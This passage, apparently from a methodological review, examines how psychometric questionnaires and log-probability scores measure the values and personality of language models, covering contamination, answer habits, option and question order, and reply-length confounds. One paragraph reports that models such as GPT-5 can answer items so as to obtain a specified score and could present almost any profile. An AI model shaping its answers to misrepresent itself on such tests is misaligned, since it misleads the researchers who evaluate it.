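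In terms of profile reliability, the drop is from about .89 to .68 on the BFI-44 and from about .73 to .61 on the PVQ-40. The smaller effect on the PVQ-40 fits the recognition explanation, since models could still identify most of the rewritten portraits. A good deal of consistency remained. Four of the eight models still answered the rewritten BFI-44 more consistently than chance, and the order of the ten values on the rewritten PVQ-40 correlated with the original order at .72 on average. Song and colleagues expected some structure to remain because a rewritten item that measures power must still relate to power.

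Consistency could fall on the rewritten items even if the model has real dispositions, because a real disposition should also show more clearly on clear items. Concrete behaviour has many causes, so a concrete item is often a noisier measure than a general statement. For example, a person who loves power may not care who chooses the restaurant, and someone may label every jar in the kitchen because of a bad memory rather than a desire for security. Many of the rewritten items also describe things that a chatbot cannot do, such as cycling to work or fixing a leaking pipe.

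The obvious control would be to give both versions to people. If human η² fell by a similar amount, the items would explain the drop in the models. Song and colleagues' experiment had no human respondents, so it can't settle whether they do, but the comparison of models before and after instruction tuning is a partial substitute.

### Does instruction tuning make models more consistent?

A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests and behave like an assistant. Song and colleagues compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions on both the original and the rewritten items. Because base models can't reliably produce one of six fixed phrases, the researchers measured the probabilities that both kinds of model assigned to numbered answer options. The figures in the table below are therefore comparable with each other but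 not with the figures above.

| Mean η² | PVQ-40, original | PVQ-40, rewritten | BFI-44, original | BFI-44, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | .417 | .453 | .379 | .192 |
| Instruction-tuned models | .613 | .447 | .361 | .163 |

Instruction tuning raised η² on the original PVQ-40 in all four pairs, but hardly changed the average on the rewritten items. The gain was smaller on the rewritten items in every pair (*p* = .0625, the lowest value possible with four pairs). Instruction tuning therefore seems to make PVQ-40 answers more consistent mainly when the value is easy to recognise. The BFI-44 shows no such pattern.

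Noisier items probably aren't the whole explanation for the instruction-tuned models' drop in consistency on the PVQ-40. If the rewritten portraits were just poor measures, the base models should have become less consistent too, but their average rose slightly, from .417 to .453. The rise came entirely from Gemma 3 4B. The other three base models' scores fell, but by much less than the instruction-tuned average did.

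The objection is stronger for the BFI-44, where rewriting had the statistically clearest effect. Rewriting roughly halved η² in both the base and the instruction-tuned models, as it would if the new items were less clear measures of personality. The cause of the effect is therefore least certain for this test.

After instruction tuning, questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points. Generation-probability scores for the same three constructs rose in seven comparisons and fell in five. The questionnaire results fit the view that instruction tuning creates dispositions, since developers train chatbots to be helpful and considerate, but the generation-probability results give that view less support.

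Tuning did change the generation-probability profiles, and in a similar way for all four pairs. Song and colleagues compared sets of changes using the cosine, which is 1 when two sets have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. The changes in generation probabilities had a mean cosine of .78 between pairs of models, but a mean cosine of −.10 with the questionnaire changes within the same pair. If tuning had created a single disposition and both methods measured it well, the generation-probability and questionnaire changes should have matched. The mismatch is evidence against the disposition explanation only to the extent that the generation-probability scores are sound.

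### Do models remember the questionnaires?

Researchers call a test contaminated when a model may have seen it in training. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), from the group behind Value Portrait, tried to measure the extent of contamination in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*. They used five tasks to study 21 models and four questionnaires: the BFI-44, the PVQ-40, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad, a test of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy.

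| Task for the model | Measure | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from the test's name and the item's number | Character changes needed, divided by average item length (0 is perfect) | 1.92 | 1.34 |
| Fill in the missing keyword of an item | Share correct | .41 | .79 |
| Choose the construct that an item measures | F1 | .95 | 1.00 |
| Give the official score for each answer option | Average error in points | 0.33 | 0.02 |
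| Answer so as to obtain a specified score | Average error in points | 0.44 | 0.11 |

Models are poor at reciting the items. The median model's recitation needs changes amounting to 90% of an item's length to match it, and the best model's, GLM-4.5's, needs 65%. Refusals inflate the average to 192%, because a long explanation of why a model won't reproduce a copyrighted text is very different from the item. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's figure, for instance, is 851%. Supplying a missing keyword is better evidence of memory, though a model can sometimes guess the word from the rest of the sentence.

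By contrast, models are very good at identifying what the items measure and how to score them. Han and colleagues count this as contamination too, but it need not involve any memory of the test. Anyone who understands English can see that having a forgiving nature is a sign of agreeableness, and even a sentence encoder matches most items to the correct trait when given a list of five. A fair control would use newly written items. Song and colleagues' rewritten items come close, and models still identified the constructs they measure with an F1 of .63 to .68. The near-perfect .95 is therefore better evidence of transparency than of contamination.

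Models also don't need to have memorised a questionnaire to answer it consistently. They can't have memorised Contreras's newly written statements from published tests, yet alpha was .93 or higher on all five scales. Familiarity with the PVQ-40 or the BFI-44 may make a model more consistent, but nobody has measured by how much.

In the last task in the table, the researchers told the model to aim for the lowest, middle or highest score on an item, and GPT-5 missed by only 0.11 points on average. A model with this ability could present almost any profile. The experiment shows only that models can do this on request, and Han and colleagues leave open whether models also adjust their answers without being asked.

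### How an answer habit raises alpha

Acquiescence, or agreement bias, is the habit of agreeing with almost any statement. If agreeing with any item on a questionnaire raises the trait score, a difference in this habit looks the same as a difference in the trait.

Suppose three models answer a four-item scale from 1 to 5. Regardless of the items' content, one always answers 5, one always 3 and one always 1. Each item has a variance of 4, for a sum of 16. The models' total scores are 20, 12 and 4, which have a variance of 64. Alpha is therefore 4/3 × (1 − 16/64) = 1. The test looks perfectly reliable, although it has measured only each model's habit of choosing the same number.

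Now suppose that two of the four items are reverse-worded. After recoding, the model that always answers 5 has scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1, the model that always answers 1 has scores of 1, 1, 5 and 5, and the third still has four scores of 3. All three totals are 12, so the apparent differences between the models disappear. Alpha can't be calculated because the totals have no variance.

All forty portraits in the PVQ-40 describe someone who holds the value, so the test has no such safeguard. In Song and colleagues' scores, for example, Qwen 2.5 7B is below 2 on seven values, and Qwen 3 30B, with five scores of 6.00, is higher on all ten. Every PVQ-40 scale therefore ranks Qwen 3 30B above Qwen 2.5 7B, which raises the scale's alpha.

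Treating the ten value scores as items of a single scale demonstrates the effect. Such a scale makes no sense, because it adds up opposing values such as power and universalism, yet its alpha is .96 across the eight models and .90 without the two extreme ones. An alpha this high for a PVQ-40 scale is therefore not evidence that the scale measures a particular value, unless the researcher has centred the scores.

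### Option order

A preference for one end of the scale can also come from the layout of the question. Some models favour the first or last option in a list, and some favour a label such as "A". *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. In one experiment it cites, Zheng and colleagues found that the older model LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%, although each letter was correct equally often. GPT-3.5 preferred C. Telling models that the options were in random order did not solve the problem.

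Song and colleagues averaged over both orders of the answer options, which cancels a preference for the first or last option. After averaging, a model that always picks the first option scores 3.5 on every PVQ item. With only one order, the same model would appear to strongly endorse, or strongly reject, all ten values.

Option order can't explain Qwen 3 30B's scores of 6.00, because an average of 6 requires the model to choose "Very much like me" both when it is at the top of the list and when it is at the bottom. The model must have responded to the meaning of the phrase or to the content of the portraits. A preference for agreement could still affect the scores, since averaging over the two orders only removes the effect of a preference for a position.

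### Reverse-worded items as a test

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used reverse-worded items to separate traits from answer habits in 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 of them open and ten proprietary. They describe each answer *x* as

$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \text{error}$$

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the respondent's trait and *b* is the answer habit. The sign *k* is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-worded one. On a five-point scale, a respondent with a trait of 4 and a habit of +1 will answer 5 to ordinary items and 3 to reverse-worded ones. Half the difference between these answers is 1, which puts the trait one point above the midpoint. Their average is 4, which puts the habit at +1.

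In a group of respondents who differ mainly in the trait, those who agree most with the ordinary items will agree least with the reverse-worded ones, so the correlation between the two averages, *r*, will be negative. If they differ mainly in habit, it will be positive. Under the model's assumptions, habit accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the variance between respondents.

Meyer and colleagues gave the models a 300-item test of the Big Five and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. The correlations for the five traits ranged from −.69 to −.82 among the people and from +.61 to +.81 among the models. Answer habits thus account for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. Five models gave every item the same number, but leaving them out did not make any correlation negative.

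Meyer and colleagues then compared 29 scales and tasks, including 24 on attitudes to risk. The more reverse-worded items a scale had, the less its items agreed, with a correlation of −.95 across the 29. Scales with almost no reverse-worded items had alphas of .85 to .96. On balanced scales agreement fell to about zero, and on one task alpha was −.52. In people the same correlation was only −.41, and items on balanced scales still agreed. The pattern held across ten ways of asking the questions, including reversing the options and reading the answer from the model's probabilities.

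Leaving out the reverse-worded items that contain a negation, such as "I do not worry", hardly changed the results, so difficulty with negation doesn't explain them. Eagerness to please doesn't either, because it would lead models to agree with everything, whereas some models favoured high numbers and others low ones. The proprietary models, which the researchers queried in April and May 2026, had weaker response biases than the open ones but were still outside the human range on average.

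It is unclear how far these results apply to values. Meyer and colleagues studied personality and risk, and the PVQ-40 can't be put through the same test because it has no reverse-worded items. The percentages also describe differences between models. If models hardly differ in a trait, even a modest answer habit will account for most of the variation between them. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five test to 244 models and found this lack of differences, with only 3% of the variance in scores coming from differences between models.

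Zierahn's team also failed to recover the five separate traits. Four of them merged into one, with correlations of .92 or more. A shared answer habit could produce this. A general tendency to give answers that look good could also produce it, since instruction tuning moved the scores towards socially desirable traits. In either case, separate scores for the four merged traits make the measurement look more detailed than it is.

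But an answer habit can't explain the high η² within a single model. A model that gives the same answer to every portrait has no variation for the value labels to explain. On the BFI-44, where 16 of the 44 items are reverse-worded, a strong habit would make items for the same trait contradict each other after recoding, which would lower η². The high η² of most models must therefore depend on the content of the items, which leaves recognition, memory and disposition as possible causes. The best-supported explanation is that answer habits cause much of the agreement across models and recognition causes some of the agreement within each model.

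### Question order

All of these studies presented each item in a fresh conversation, except in some of Meyer and colleagues' extra conditions. If a researcher asks the questions in the same conversation, the model can adapt its later answers to its earlier ones, so the order of the questions may affect the scores.

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) gave 25 open models two personality questionnaires, the BFI-44 and the Short Dark Triad, with the questions in 250 random orders. Even at temperature 0, a model's answer to the same question changed with the order. Larger models were steadier, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Answers were just as unstable when the questions were rewritten to suit chatbots, so the instability isn't simply due to asking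 models about human life.

Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the context made models under 50 billion parameters less stable and the four larger ones more stable. Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, usually increased the variation. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model produces a different justification each time, which leads to a different answer.

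They conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour, which goes further than their questionnaire data support. A standard deviation of 0.3 on one question would also matter less if the shifts were independent, because averaging nine questions would reduce it to 0.1. But an early answer can pull many later ones in the same direction, and averaging doesn't cancel out such shifts. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) are less pessimistic in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*. They varied the items and prompts in tests of sexism, racism and morality, and found moderate reliability in 17 models.

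## How does reply length distort a score built from log-probabilities?

A generation-probability score avoids the answer habits that distort questionnaires, because the model never picks an option from a scale. But the score depends on the length of the replies, so a difference in length can look like a difference in values.

### Why extra tokens lower the sum

By the chain rule of probability, the summed score is the log-probability of the whole reply. For a reply *r* of *T* tokens to a scenario *s*:

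$$\log P(r \mid s) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid s, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

No term in the sum can be positive, so an extra token lowers the total or, at best, leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a model assigns two replies the same average log-probability, −1.5 per token. If one reply has 100 tokens and the other has 120, their summed scores are −150 and −180. By this measure, the shorter reply is e³⁰ (about ten trillion) times as probable, even though the per-token averages are equal.

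Adding up the log-probabilities of a reply's tokens correctly gives the log-probability of the whole reply. A particular long text is less probable than a particular short one because many more long texts are possible. Similarly, a specific sequence of ten fair coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024, while a specific sequence of twenty has a probability of about 1 in a million. The second probability is lower only because there are more tosses. It is a mistake to read a shorter reply's higher probability as the model's preference for what that reply recommends.

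Deleting the last sentence of a reply makes the problem obvious. The summed score goes up, or at best stays the same, even if the sentence had nothing to do with any value. (This assumes that the score leaves out the special token that marks the end of a reply. With that token included, a reply that stops in an odd place loses some of the gain.)

The same problem arises in multiple-choice tests that count the option with the highest log-probability as the model's answer. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, and *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) both warn that the raw sum of log-probabilities puts long options at a disadvantage. Researchers can check whether a length correction improves accuracy on those tests, but questions about values have no answer key, so a length error can go unnoticed.

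### When length becomes a confound

Reply length confounds the scores when the replies for one value are longer on average than those for another. Value Portrait's tagging rule does not take length into account, so it does not prevent such differences. If the average length were the same for every value, length would add noise to the scores but would not systematically raise or lower the score for any value.

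Even a small difference in length can distort the score. Qwen 2.5 72B's summed scores for benevolence and power are 36 apart. At a log-probability of −1.5 per token, a model with no preference between the two values would produce the same gap if its typical power reply were 24 tokens longer, which is about one long sentence.

Length can also affect checks on the method. To test whether the fixed replies were plausible for the models, Song and colleagues had each model write ten answers per scenario and ranked these with the five fixed replies by summed score. The best fixed reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15, and a median rank of 1 in four of the eight models. But ranking by sums favours shorter texts, so if the models' own answers were longer than the fixed replies, the check overstates how plausible the fixed replies are.

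### How length can lower or raise reliability

Random variation in reply length makes a score less reliable. If replies for some values tend to be longer than for others, the score can look more reliable even though it is measuring length rather than the values. The reliability formula for value means, *V*/(*V* + *E*/*n*), shows both effects. In the invented cases below, each of ten values has 20 replies from separate scenarios, and each token lowers a reply's log-probability by 1.5.

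| Case | Variance between values (*V*) | Error variance of one reply (*E*) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies are equally long | 100 | 900 | .69 |
| Lengths vary at random, with a standard deviation of 30 tokens | 100 | 900 + 2,025 | .41 |
| The model has no value differences, but average lengths differ between values, with a standard deviation of 15 tokens | 506 | 900 + 2,025 | .78 |

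In the middle row, 30 tokens at 1.5 each add a standard deviation of 45 (a variance of 2,025) to the scores, which makes the real differences between values harder to detect. The last row has no real differences between values. Its variance of 506 comes entirely from length (15 × 1.5 = 22.5, and 22.5² ≈ 506), yet it has the highest reliability of the three.

A split-half test cannot detect the problem in the last row. If power replies are longer than benevolence replies throughout the dataset, they will be longer in both halves, and power will rank lower in both. Splitting by scenario does not help, because the difference in length is tied to the tags rather than to particular scenarios.

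The summed log-probability of a long reply is also noisier. If the log-probabilities of single tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, their sum has a standard deviation of 20 over 100 tokens and 40 over 400 tokens. A few very long replies can therefore dominate the average score for a value.

### The per-token mean

The simplest correction is to divide the summed score by the number of tokens. This can reverse the order of two replies:

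| | Tokens | Average per token | Summed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 100 | −1.5 | −150 |
| Reply B | 120 | −1.4 | −168 |

A has the higher summed log-probability, but B has the higher mean per token. B's sum is 18 lower than A's because of two opposing effects. B is 20 tokens longer, which lowers its sum by 29 at the two replies' average of −1.45 per token. B's tokens average 0.1 higher in log-probability, which raises its sum by 11 over the replies' average length of 110 tokens. The per-token mean keeps only the difference in predictability.

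The mean is the logarithm of the typical probability of one token in the reply (about .22 for A and .25 for B), whereas the sum is the logarithm of the whole reply's probability. Song and colleagues kept the sum as their main measure because it describes the complete response, and used the per-token mean as a check. The choice changes how well the value profiles agree with the questionnaires.

Dividing by length removes the effect of length only if the summed score is proportional to length, which it may not be. A model could begin a reply in many ways, so any particular opening tends to be improbable. Suppose every token adds −1.4 to the sum and the opening adds an extra −10. A reply of 50 tokens then has a sum of −80 and a mean of −1.60, while a reply of 200 tokens has a sum of −290 and a mean of −1.45. Summing therefore scores the long reply too low, and averaging overcorrects by scoring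 it too high.

### Why the mean can favour long sentences

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, found a bias of this kind in the selection of training data. Developers who train a model on worked solutions sometimes pick those to which the model already assigns the highest mean log-probability per token. Wang and colleagues collected 16,000 solutions to 800 mathematics problems from four reasoning models and scored them with a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The solutions with the highest means tended to have longer steps, where a step is roughly a paragraph or a sentence of the reasoning.

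Their explanation is that the first token of each step is hard to predict, because the reasoning could go in several directions at that point. Let *Z* be the share of tokens that begin a step, *F* the average log-probability of these first tokens and *R* the average for the rest. The mean is then

$$\text{mean} = Z \cdot F + (1-Z) \cdot R$$

Because *F* is much lower than *R*, longer steps raise the mean by making *Z* smaller. For example, an eight-token step beginning "But again" has a first-token log-probability of −6.69 and a mean of −2.15. A 67-token step with the same opening has a first-token log-probability of −5.48 and a mean of −0.41.

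The first tokens account for only roughly a third of the gap in this example, since the means without them are still about −1.51 and −0.33. The short step's second and third tokens, at −4.38 and −2.46, are improbable too. It seems that the whole beginning of a step is hard to predict, and that a long step has more easy tokens to raise its mean.

The total length of a solution had a much weaker effect than the length of its steps, so the per-token mean does not simply increase with the length of the text. If advice behaves like mathematical reasoning, which none of these studies tested, replies with long sentences would have higher means than replies with short ones. Suppose the first token of every sentence has a log-probability of −5 and every other token has one of −1.2. Sentences of 10 tokens then have a mean of −1.58 and sentences of 25 tokens have a mean of −1.35, a larger difference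 than the one between replies A and B.

### Tokenizers and stock phrases

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and different models have different tokenizers. If one model divides a reply into 100 tokens and another divides it into 120, and both assign it a summed log-probability of −150, the means per token are −1.50 and −1.25. The whole reply is equally probable under both models, but the second model's higher mean suggests a stronger preference for it.

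The effect also occurs within one model. A tokenizer may split a rare word such as "geocaching" into several pieces. The first piece may be improbable, but the others are almost certain after it and raise the mean. Replies that suggest unusual activities may therefore score slightly higher because of how their words are split.

Some researchers divide by characters or bytes instead of tokens, which makes the divisor the same for every model. However, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that log-probabilities still varied with text length after division by bytes on HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible ending for a short description. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) compared dividing by characters with dividing by tokens on several tests. Characters often gave better results on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, but some versions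 of the trained models did better with tokens.

Stock phrases lower the sum of a reply's log-probabilities but raise the mean. For example, suppose a reply has 80 tokens at −1.5 each, for a sum of −120. Chatbots write openings like "I'm sorry to hear you're going through this" so often that each token might score −0.2. Adding 20 such tokens lowers the sum to −124 but raises the mean from −1.50 to −1.24, even though the advice is unchanged. If sympathetic openings are more common in benevolence replies than in power replies, the per-token mean will favour benevolence for a reason that has more to do with how chatbots usually open replies than with the goals the advice supports.

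### Sequence perplexity and the World Values Survey

Perplexity is e raised to the power of minus the per-token mean log-probability, so a lower perplexity means a more predictable text. Replies A and B have perplexities of about 4.5 and 4.1.

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, tested how stable this measure is. They gave language models 206 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and priorities, and obtained answers in three ways:

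- **Token logit:** the probability of the option's label, such as "A".
- **Sequence perplexity:** the perplexity of the complete option, such as "A. Strongly agree".
- **Text generation:** the option that the model chose in each of ten sampled answers.

For sequence perplexity, they turned the results into shares by dividing each option's inverse perplexity by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{1/\text{ppl}_i}{\sum_j 1/\text{ppl}_j}$$

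They then changed the wording of the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and replaced letters with numbers, none of which affects the meaning of a question. Sequence perplexity was the most stable of the three methods on average, although all of them varied considerably. Didenko and colleagues cite this result as a challenge to earlier work that favoured free text.

The finding is about format and provides little evidence about length, because the survey's options are a few words long and differ in length much less than paragraphs of advice do. Shen and colleagues also point out that a method that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

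Part of the perplexity method's stability may come from averaging over tokens. All the options are printed in the prompt, so once the model has produced a label, the words that follow are nearly certain. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of .8 and "B" .2, and each label is followed by four tokens with a probability of 1. The geometric mean over the five tokens is .96 for A and .72 for B, which normalize to shares of .57 and .43. If a change of format swaps the two label probabilities, A's share falls by .60 under the token method and by .14 under the perplexity method, although the preferred option flips in both.

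Shen and colleagues' results fit this account. In every model, the distance between answer distributions under different instructions was lower for sequence perplexity. When they counted only how often the preferred option changed, which flattening does not affect, they reported a clear advantage only in the Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral model families.

They also found that some models put more probability on a label with a space in front of it, which is a different token from the label alone. Scoring the wrong token changed the preferred answer in more than half the cases. This problem matters for short options, whereas one wrong token in a 100-token reply would matter much less.

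### Matching the lengths

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by comparing replies of the same length. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests whether models understand certain sentence patterns. After "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma", it measures the probability of a sentence saying that helping Emma is harder than helping Lisa, and then of the same sentence with the names swapped. Both versions contain the same words, so neither length nor vocabulary can explain a difference in probability.

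Replies that express different values must differ in wording, but they can be close in length. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, use an inventory of 96 everyday situations, each with six first-person replies that express three negative beliefs about oneself (worthless, unlovable, incapable) and their opposites. They wrote the replies to be similar in length, and in a typical item the standard deviation of the lengths is a fifth of the average. They still score each reply by its mean log-probability per token, and take the highest-scoring reply as the model's choice without having the model generate any text.

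After ten open models were trained on short reactions written from one of the six beliefs, they chose the reply for that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before, on kinds of questions the training had not covered. Reply length is unlikely to explain the increase, because the replies were the same before and after training and each of the six beliefs was the target in turn.

Matching reply lengths is harder with an existing dataset. If someone shortens the replies in Value Portrait, the tags may no longer apply, since people rated the original wording. Keeping only replies of similar length preserves the tags but leaves fewer items, and self-direction has only 11 before any are removed. Two replies that match in length under one tokenizer may also differ under another.

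### Modelling the effect of length

Instead of changing the replies, a researcher can estimate how much each token costs and adjust for it. For reply *i*, tagged with value *c*, the regression is

$$L_i = \alpha_c + \beta T_i + e_i$$

where *β* is the average effect of one more token and *α* is the value's score after adjustment for length. Unlike the per-token mean, this formula allows for a fixed cost at the beginning of a reply.

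The regression has to include the value terms. If the researcher regresses the scores on length alone and keeps the residuals, *β* will absorb part of any real difference between values whose replies differ in length. Even with the value terms, the estimate of *β* depends on variation in reply length within each value. When nearly all the power replies are long and nearly all the benevolence replies are short, the researcher can't separate the effect of length from the effect of value. The formula also assumes that each additional token lowers the log-probability by the same average amount for every value. The researcher has to decide separately how to handle replies with several tags.

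Wang and colleagues used a regression to remove the effect of *Z*, the share of tokens that begin a step. The estimated coefficient was −0.68 across all the solutions but ranged from −0.23 to −1.28 depending on which model wrote them, so a correction estimated from one set of texts may be wrong for another. Models trained on the solutions chosen with the adjusted score were still about 9 percentage points more accurate on average than models trained with an existing selection method.

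### Subtracting the reply's general probability

Another correction compares the reply's probability in the scenario with its probability after a neutral prompt:

$$\log P(r \mid s) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* calls this method pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It removes a model's bias towards options that are likely whatever the question is. Each token contributes its log-probability with the scenario minus its log-probability without it. This difference can be positive or negative, so an extra token no longer has to lower the total. Stock phrases and the later pieces of rare words contribute little, because they are predictable with or without the scenario.

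Length can still matter because a long reply has more tokens that refer to the scenario, and each can add to the difference. The result also depends on the choice of neutral prompt.

More seriously, the subtraction can remove the value being measured. If a model favours considerate replies whatever the prompt, they will be more probable after the neutral prompt too, and the preference will disappear from the score. When Wu and colleagues subtracted each reply's score after the prompt "Say something.", the effect of training in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 22 percentage points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. They conclude that this belief was largely independent of the situation. PMI may therefore be the wrong correction for a disposition expected in many situations.

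### Comparing replies to the same scenario

Value Portrait scores different values on different sets of scenarios, and each value has tagged replies in 9 to 45 of them. If the replies in the power scenarios happen to be long or unusual, whether or not they are tagged with power, power will get a low score regardless of the model's values.

Subtracting the average of all five replies to the same scenario solves this particular problem:

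$$d_{q,i} = L_{q,i} - \frac{L_{q,1} + L_{q,2} + L_{q,3} + L_{q,4} + L_{q,5}}{5}$$

The difference shows whether the model assigns a higher probability to reply *i* than to the alternatives, and anything that affects all five replies equally cancels out. Differences in length among the five still affect the score, so it makes sense to use per-token means or length-adjusted scores instead of sums.

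The result depends on the alternatives, so a mediocre reply scores well beside four implausible ones. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) compares pairs of answers by the difference between their per-token means, and similarly notes that this measures a relative preference between two fixed candidates, not a probability over everything the model might have written. A scenario whose five replies all had the same tag would contribute nothing.

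### Comparing two versions of one model

A researcher who wants to know what training changed can score the same replies before and after it:

$$\Delta_i = L_i^{\text{after}} - L_i^{\text{before}}$$

The text and the tokenizer are usually the same in both versions of the model, so much of the length effect cancels, but not all of it. If training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1, a 100-token reply loses 10 and a 120-token reply loses 12. Dividing the change by the number of tokens removes this difference.

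Training can also change a model's style, which moves the scores for reasons unrelated to the trait being measured. Wu and colleagues trained three models on emotionally neutral replies as a control, and these models still chose the "worthy" reply 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Models trained on the "worthy" belief exceeded the controls by only 5 to 17 points. Without the controls, Wu and colleagues would have attributed much of the shift to the belief. Such comparisons also do not measure which values the model had before training.

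### Ranking values by length alone

All of these corrections depend on assumptions, so it helps to know how much reply length could distort the scores in a particular dataset. A length-only baseline can estimate this. The researcher counts the tokens in each reply, averages the counts in the same two steps as the real score, and ranks the values from the shortest average reply to the longest. The result is the profile a model would get if it assigned every token the same probability.

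The researcher can then compare this length ranking with a model's summed profile. If the two are nearly identical, the log-probabilities add little to a word count. If they are unrelated, length probably doesn't determine the profile. The researcher should also compare the length ranking with the model's questionnaire profile. If it matches that profile as closely as the generation-probability ranking does, the agreement between the two methods is not evidence that they measure the same values.

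Song and colleagues' published scores give a reason to run this test. Benevolence has the highest summed score in seven of the eight models and the second highest in the other. Hedonism is last in five models and eighth or ninth in the rest. The average rank correlation between two models' profiles works out at about .56, although the models come from four families. Similar training could explain this similarity, but all eight models also scored the same replies. Anything that raises the probability of the benevolence replies and lowers that of the hedonism replies in every model, including their length, would produce the same pattern.

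With only ten values, a rank correlation has to reach about .65 to be statistically significant, so a moderate match with the baseline is hard to interpret. Researchers can learn more from single replies by calculating how much of the variance in their summed scores the token count explains. Even a strong relationship doesn't prove that the value differences are artefacts, because the values might still differ after adjustment for length. For per-token means, researchers should run the baseline from longest to shortest instead, and repeat it with average sentence length.

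## Do the two methods give the same value profile?

Song and colleagues scored eight open models with both methods, and the results mostly disagree. On average, a model's generation-probability ranking of the ten values has a rank correlation of .31 with its PVQ-40 ranking and .28 with its ranking on the 21-item PVQ-21. The two questionnaires correlate with each other at .74. This could mean that questionnaires give a stable but misleading picture of what a model tends to write. It could also mean that the generation-probability scores contain a lot of error, which would weaken their correlation with any other measure.

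### The comparison, model by model

Song and colleagues compared only the order of the values. Without ties, the rank correlation for ten values is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{990}$$

where *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks. For Qwen 2.5 72B, both methods put benevolence, universalism and self-direction in the top three places and achievement and power near the bottom. They disagree about hedonism, which is joint fourth on the PVQ-40 and last by generation probability. That one value contributes 30.25 of the total of 46.5 for Σ*d*², and the correlation is .72. Without hedonism it would be .92.

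No other model comes close to .72 on the PVQ-40:

| Model | PVQ-40 with PVQ-21 | Summed score with PVQ-40 | Summed score with PVQ-21 | Per-token mean with PVQ-40 | Per-token mean with PVQ-21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | .90 | .72 | .64 | .55 | .44 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .46 | .45 | .40 | −.27 | −.15 |
| Qwen 3 235B | .67 | .52 | .46 | .14 | −.08 |
| Qwen 3 30B | .85 | −.08 | −.10 | −.58 | −.60 |
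| Gemma 3 27B | .94 | .26 | .34 | .15 | −.06 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .88 | .10 | .24 | −.36 | −.43 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .81 | .27 | .36 | −.08 | −.20 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | .42 | .26 | −.11 | .13 | −.20 |
| Mean | .74 | .31 | .28 | −.04 | −.16 |

In all eight models, the two questionnaires agree better with each other than with the generation probabilities when scores are summed. The average gap in agreement is .45, with a 95% interval of .25 to .65 (*p* = .004, the lowest value possible with eight models). The gap is tiny for Qwen 2.5 7B.

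The average result for personality is similar. The BFI-44 and its ten-item version, the BFI-10, correlate at .77, while the generation probabilities correlate at .26 with the BFI-44 and .11 with the BFI-10. But a ranking of five traits is a very crude measure. For Qwen 3 235B, the generation-probability ranking correlates at .90 with the BFI-44, while the two questionnaires correlate at only .21 with each other.

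In the published value scores, hedonism ranks lower by generation probability than on the PVQ-40 in all eight models, and its average rank drops from 4.75 to 9.5. Power ranks higher in all eight, but it is last on the PVQ-40 in seven of them, so in those it could only rise or stay last. These scores don't support an earlier version of the study, which stated that no construct rises or falls in every model and concluded that the disagreement depends on the model. Leaving hedonism out raises the mean correlation from .31 to about .43. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from hedonism alone, and that part could have a single cause, such as something about the replies tagged hedonism.

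Most of the modest agreement between the two methods is common across models rather than specific to each one. If both methods detect a model's own priorities, its generation-probability ranking should match its own questionnaire ranking better than other models' questionnaire rankings. In the published scores, the average correlation is .31 with the model's own PVQ-40 ranking and .23 with those of the other seven models. Nearly all the models rank benevolence high on the questionnaire and nearly all assign high probabilities to the benevolence replies, so almost any pairing of models produces a positive correlation.

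### Do the short questionnaires reuse items?

The .74 and .77 are meant to show how well two measures of the same thing can agree. They are too high if the short questionnaire reuses items from the long one, because the quirks of each shared item then affect both scores. The short BFI-10 takes its statements from the BFI-44. Researchers usually describe the PVQ-21 as a shortened PVQ-40, but Song and colleagues do not discuss the overlap or report how many portraits the two forms share.

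A rough calculation shows how much the overlap could matter. Average reliability is about .73 for the PVQ-40 and .89 for the BFI-44. The calculation assumes four items per value in the PVQ-40 and two in the PVQ-21, and about nine items per trait in the BFI-44 and two in the BFI-10.

| | PVQ-40 with PVQ-21 | BFI-44 with BFI-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected correlation with no shared items | .65 | .76 |
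| Expected correlation if the short form is a subset of the long one | .89 | .85 |
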